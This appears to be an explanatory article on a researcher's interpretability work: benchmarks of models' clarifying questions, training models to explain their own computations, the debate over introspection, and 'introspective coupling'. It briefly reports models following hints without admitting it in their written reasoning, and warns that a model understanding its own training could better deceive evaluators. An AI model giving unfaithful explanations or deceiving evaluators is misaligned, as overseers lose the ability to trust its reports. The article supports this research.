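| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
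| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |

The mathematics problems were easier partly because they had only 3.5 variables on average, compared with 38 in logic and 46 in planning. Even so, an ordinary search program that traced up to ten steps found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

Poor reasoning doesn't fully explain the failures. Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and kept only the problems a model could then solve. On these, Gemini's score for choosing the right question rose to 53.8% in planning but stayed at 37.4% in logic. The models also rarely answered "not sure" when they lacked information. In a mixed set of planning problems where that was the right answer 41.8% of the time, Gemini gave it in 1.4% of cases, Claude in 4.6% and GPT-4o in 0.7%.

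All four models are now old, and choosing from a list is easier than writing a question. *LHAW* (2026) tested newer models on long tasks with missing details, where they could ask a simulated user their own questions. A language model then classified the faults in those questions. In runs where a model asked anything, the classifier flagged GPT-5.2 for asking unnecessary questions 38% of the time and Gemini models for asking too little 31% of the time. Across all models, the rate of asking too little was 26% overall and 48% in runs where the task failed.

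## Why does she train models to explain themselves, and where does she work now?

The reasons chatbots give for their answers don't always match what produced those answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Li's earlier research had used outside tools, such as probes and activation patching, to find out what a model computes. She then began using the results from such tools as training data, so that a model could learn to report them in words.

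### Learning to report experiments

Li did this work with Guo, Andreas, and Vincent Huang and Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab. Their paper appeared in November 2025, and the revision of February 2026 lists Li under both Transluce and MIT. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to answer three kinds of question:

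- **What does an internal feature respond to?** A feature is a direction in the model's representations, written as a list of numbers v. Its activation on a token is the dot product of v with the token's representation. If it is high on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks representations down into simpler components, and the descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database.
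- **What happens if part of a representation changes?** The model completes "Paris is the capital of", but with some of its numbers replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
- **Which part of the input mattered?** A multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: A". The explainer has to predict whether the model's answer would change without the hint, and to what.

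For the last two kinds, the team found the right answers by running the model with and without the change. Training then minimised

−E_q [ log p(E = T(M, q) | q) ]

where M is the model to be explained, q is a question about it, and T(M, q) is the answer from the tool or experiment. The formula rewards the explainer for giving that answer a high probability. To ask about a feature, the team inserted v into the explainer's input as if it were the representation of a word.

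The explainer starts as a copy of the target model, M. Training changes only the copy, so its explanations describe M and may not fit the copy itself. Li and her co-authors acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they think explaining existing models is more useful than insisting on the strict definition.

### Does a model have an advantage in explaining itself?

The team tested whether a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them, an advantage called privileged access. The model being explained was Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. Each explainer described 1,550 features that it had not seen in training, and a language model judged how closely the descriptions matched those in the database.

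The team also tried whole representations of ordinary text and differences between the representations of paired sentences. The database has no descriptions of these, so the score is 100 times the correlation between the activations predicted from a description and the real ones.

| Explainer | New features (judge) | Whole representations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
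| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no explanation training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The nearest-neighbour method reuses the description of the most similar training feature. The copy beat it by almost 18 points, so its performance reflects more than memorised descriptions. The copy also beat Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. However, two closely related Llama models did just as well on new features, so the advantage isn't unique to the target.

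Results from the 70-billion-parameter Llama suggest that similar representations helped more than size. Its representations are longer than the smaller model's, so it needed a matrix to convert the smaller model's numbers into its own format. It scored 63.9 when the matrix started out random, and 74.1 when the team had first trained the matrix to match the two models' representations of ordinary text.

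Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object to calling such an advantage introspection. They argue that a model already works in its own format, while a different model has to learn a translation first. The advantage would then come from architecture, not from a special process for observing itself. This criticism applies directly to Li's trained explainers, and the 70-billion-parameter results support it. Li and her co-authors also think that similar representations explain the scores, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to call the advantage introspection.

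The other two kinds of question were about Qwen3-8B. Its trained copy gave a fully correct answer in 64.0% of the activation-patching cases, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. On the hint questions, the copy scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%. Without explanation training, Qwen scored 5.0% on activation patching and 8.9% on hints, and it rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer.

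The large gap on hints could arise without any inspection of internal states. A copy of Qwen can estimate how Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, but Llama has to predict another model's answers. Singh and colleagues raise the same problem with an earlier study by Felix Binder and colleagues, who had noted it themselves.

Singh and colleagues' experiments bear less directly on Li's results, because they tested models without explanation training. In one set, Llama models received sentences with labels based on the models' own activations and had to label new sentences. They often succeeded, but on one version of the task, a simple classifier given only the input did about as well. On another version, where random relabelling had removed any link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy dropped close to that of always guessing the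 most common label.

In a second experiment, models had to detect whether someone had added a concept to their activations. They could not reliably distinguish this from a prompt telling them to be obsessed with the concept. Li's comparison models partly address the first problem, since Llama read the same questions and hints as Qwen. Llama's 58.1% shows how much one outside model could learn to predict from the text, though a better one might predict more.

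Whatever its cause, the advantage means that less training data is needed. With 1,024 training features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, Llama's copy reached 71% of its final judge score. This was about 54 points, close to the 58.5 that nearest neighbours reached with all the data. Qwen reached only 35% of its own, lower final score. Descriptions of features take a lot of resources to produce, so needing fewer of them matters even if a psychologist wouldn't call what the copy does introspection.

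### The case for introspective interpretability

Li set out the wider programme in a February 2026 essay, *Introspective Interpretability* (Li). MIT's copy is dated 5 February 2024, but its citation gives 2026 and it discusses papers from 2025. Her example is a model that diagnoses acid reflux. A doctor could examine the model with special tools or, if training had made its answers faithful, simply ask it a follow-up question.

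Li defines a model as introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its explanations and its workings or behaviour. Self-consistency means the explanations are accurate. For example, if a model's diagnosis follows the user's suggestion against the clinical evidence, its explanation should include the influence of that suggestion.

The causal part requires the model's behavior and its description of itself to change together. If further training makes the model less likely to agree with users, its self-description should change too. Li also wants the reverse: training the model to describe itself as ignoring users' suggestions should make it ignore them. She concedes that there may be no method that can enforce this for every kind of training.

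Privileged access, the remaining part, means that the model explains itself better than a second model that has the same resources and can access the first model's inputs and outputs. The second model could run the first and observe what it does, so the first would gain no advantage just by simulating itself. This test is stricter than the hint experiment, where the explainers received the question and the hint but not Qwen's answers.

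Li compares the state of interpretability research to that of language models before ChatGPT, which brought mostly years-old technology to the public through a general chat interface. She argues that interpretability tools have become more powerful but still answer a limited set of questions about fairly small models, and that few users have access to them. Analyzing a model's internals by hand gives faithful explanations but is slow, while a model's written reasoning is easy to read but not guaranteed to be faithful. She hopes that models trained to explain themselves can give explanations that are nearly as easy to use as written reasoning and more reliable.

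She also expects benefits that an outside explainer can't offer. Training a model to behave as it says it does could push it towards mechanisms that people can describe. A user could then ask it to ignore a patient's gender, and it would comply more reliably than with an ordinary prompt. The model might also combine skills, as language models do when they learn many tasks, and answer kinds of questions about itself that it wasn't trained to answer.

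Li's claim that introspective methods beat outside ones of the same scale is true by definition, because she counts a method as introspective only if it beats them. Her argument still needs evidence that such methods exist for the explanations people need. She expects privileged access to hold for many kinds of explanation, but acknowledges that the evidence so far comes from narrow tasks.

The first open problem Li lists is that many training examples are too easy. Anyone can tell that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can learn the answer without examining itself. Training a model to explain itself might also weaken its other abilities, or teach it one type of explanation that doesn't carry over to others. It's unclear how much detail users need, since few would benefit from hearing which neuron was active. Li also asks how much introspection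 ordinary training already produces, though she doubts that it will produce explanations that locate a computation inside the network.

Li thinks strong forms of consciousness or self-awareness are unlikely to emerge in current models, even if those models meet her definition. She also wants to keep the older tools to supply training data and check the explanations. Li and her colleagues warn that faithful-sounding explanations could lead people to trust a model too much, and that a model that better understands its own training might become better at deceiving its evaluators.

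### Old explanations, new behaviour

The essay also raises the problem that the right answers used in training can go out of date. Training a model to explain itself may change how it behaves, and the explanations it is learning from would then no longer be accurate. Producing new ones throughout training would take a lot of computation.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, June 2026), with Li as last author, suggests that this may often be unnecessary. The team trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own behaviour, using fixed explanations of how it behaved before this training. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it. The training explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model now answers B in both cases, that explanation is wrong about its present behaviour. The team checked whether the model described its original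 behaviour or its present behaviour.

They used three tasks, each with a removable part of the input that might affect the response:

| Task | Removable part | Cases of disagreement in which the model described its present behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | A suggested answer | 79% |
| Moral judgements of Reddit posts | An instruction framing the story | 82% |
| Answering or refusing requests | A description of the user's role | 63% |

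Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. It appeared only when they also held the model's behaviour near its starting point, a technique known as regularization. The training minimised

explanation error + λ · behavioural drift

where drift measures how far the model's probabilities for ordinary responses have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the penalty for moving them. The main experiments used λ = 1. With λ = 0, behaviour drifted much further and the result reversed, so that the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. On the multiple-choice task, a λ of about 0.005 was already enough to produce the effect.

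The first trained model scored about 88% when explaining its own current behaviour and 78.5% when explaining the original Qwen's. To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, the team trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain it. The copy also scored 78.5%, so the team ruled out that possibility.

Regularization may work by keeping the training explanations mostly correct. To test this, the team rewrote the explanations at every step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% agreed and collapsed at 60% or below. But it also appeared when all the explanations described a Llama model and only 53% agreed with those for the original Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with a general threshold of 70%. Accuracy on current behaviour fell from 88% to 69% in that case. Some of the difference may arise because the first experiment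 used random errors and a higher learning rate, which means larger adjustments at each training step.

Guo and colleagues also report evidence that agreement is not a complete explanation. Raising the learning rate increased both the drift and the advantage for present behaviour, whereas the theory would predict a smaller advantage. Some lighter forms of fine-tuning changed behaviour less but produced no coupling.

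The team used activation patching to look inside the model, replacing representations at many layers and positions and measuring the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the regularized model, compared with 0.53 without regularization and 0.20 in the original model. The explanation apparently draws on much of the same computation as the answer. For the answer without the hint, though, the effects corresponded in only one direction of replacement.

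This partly addresses another worry of Singh and colleagues, that fine-tuning may install a special mechanism for the task instead of developing a general ability. A mechanism entirely separate from the one that produces the answer would be unlikely to give such a high correlation. But the correlation doesn't meet their standard for introspection in the strong sense, which requires a second process that monitors the first and can fail independently of it, as when a person answers correctly but misjudges how reliable the answer is. Shared computation is useful for accurate reports, but it isn't evidence of a separate monitor. Guo and colleagues don't claim that their models have such awareness.

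The result would be most useful for detecting changes that developers didn't intend. The team therefore combined explanation training with other training that altered the model's behaviour. Some of this training used warm, empathetic replies, which tend to make models agree with users more. The model's explanations reflected the changes in its behaviour, even though it wasn't trained on any new explanations. In another test, the model was trained on answers to nonsense questions about imaginary science, but not on explanations of those answers. It could explain its answers with 90.5% accuracy, and with 79.8% accuracy on new nonsense questions.

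Training one model to explain refusals lowered its score by about 5 points on a test of school mathematics and 6.7 on a test of truthfulness, while most other scores changed little. Each model learned only one task, with a fixed form of question. The method needs examples in which the behaviour varies, and these were scarce for refusals because Qwen rarely began refusing when the user's role changed. The ICML conference also lists a version of the paper, which Guo and colleagues subtitled *LMs Explain Themselves Better Than Training Targets*.

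### Her position in 2026

Li brought these projects together in a talk at the University of Chicago on 9 March 2026, at a joint colloquium of the computer science department and the Data Science Institute, according to UChicago CS. The abstract says that language models commonly invent facts, adapt poorly to users and give unfaithful explanations. Li proposed to address these failures through the models' internal models of the world, the user and themselves, respectively. The part on world models drew on her state-tracking research, and the part on user models drew on her work on preferences. In the preference work, the user model is partly external, since OPEN keeps its estimates of what a person likes in a separate probability model.

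Her Rising Stars award comes from a programme that invites women who are graduate students, postdocs or other doctoral-level researchers to a two-day workshop on early academic careers. The 2025 workshop had 70 invited participants, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Connie Chau, Vaidehi Srinivas, and Yi Yang Selected for EECS Rising Stars*.

The June 2026 paper on coupling still lists Li under MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department. Argonne National Laboratory's notice of her completed doctorate names no new employer. Her homepage didn't name one either as of early December 2026, when it was still advertising for an undergraduate researcher to start in autumn 2024.
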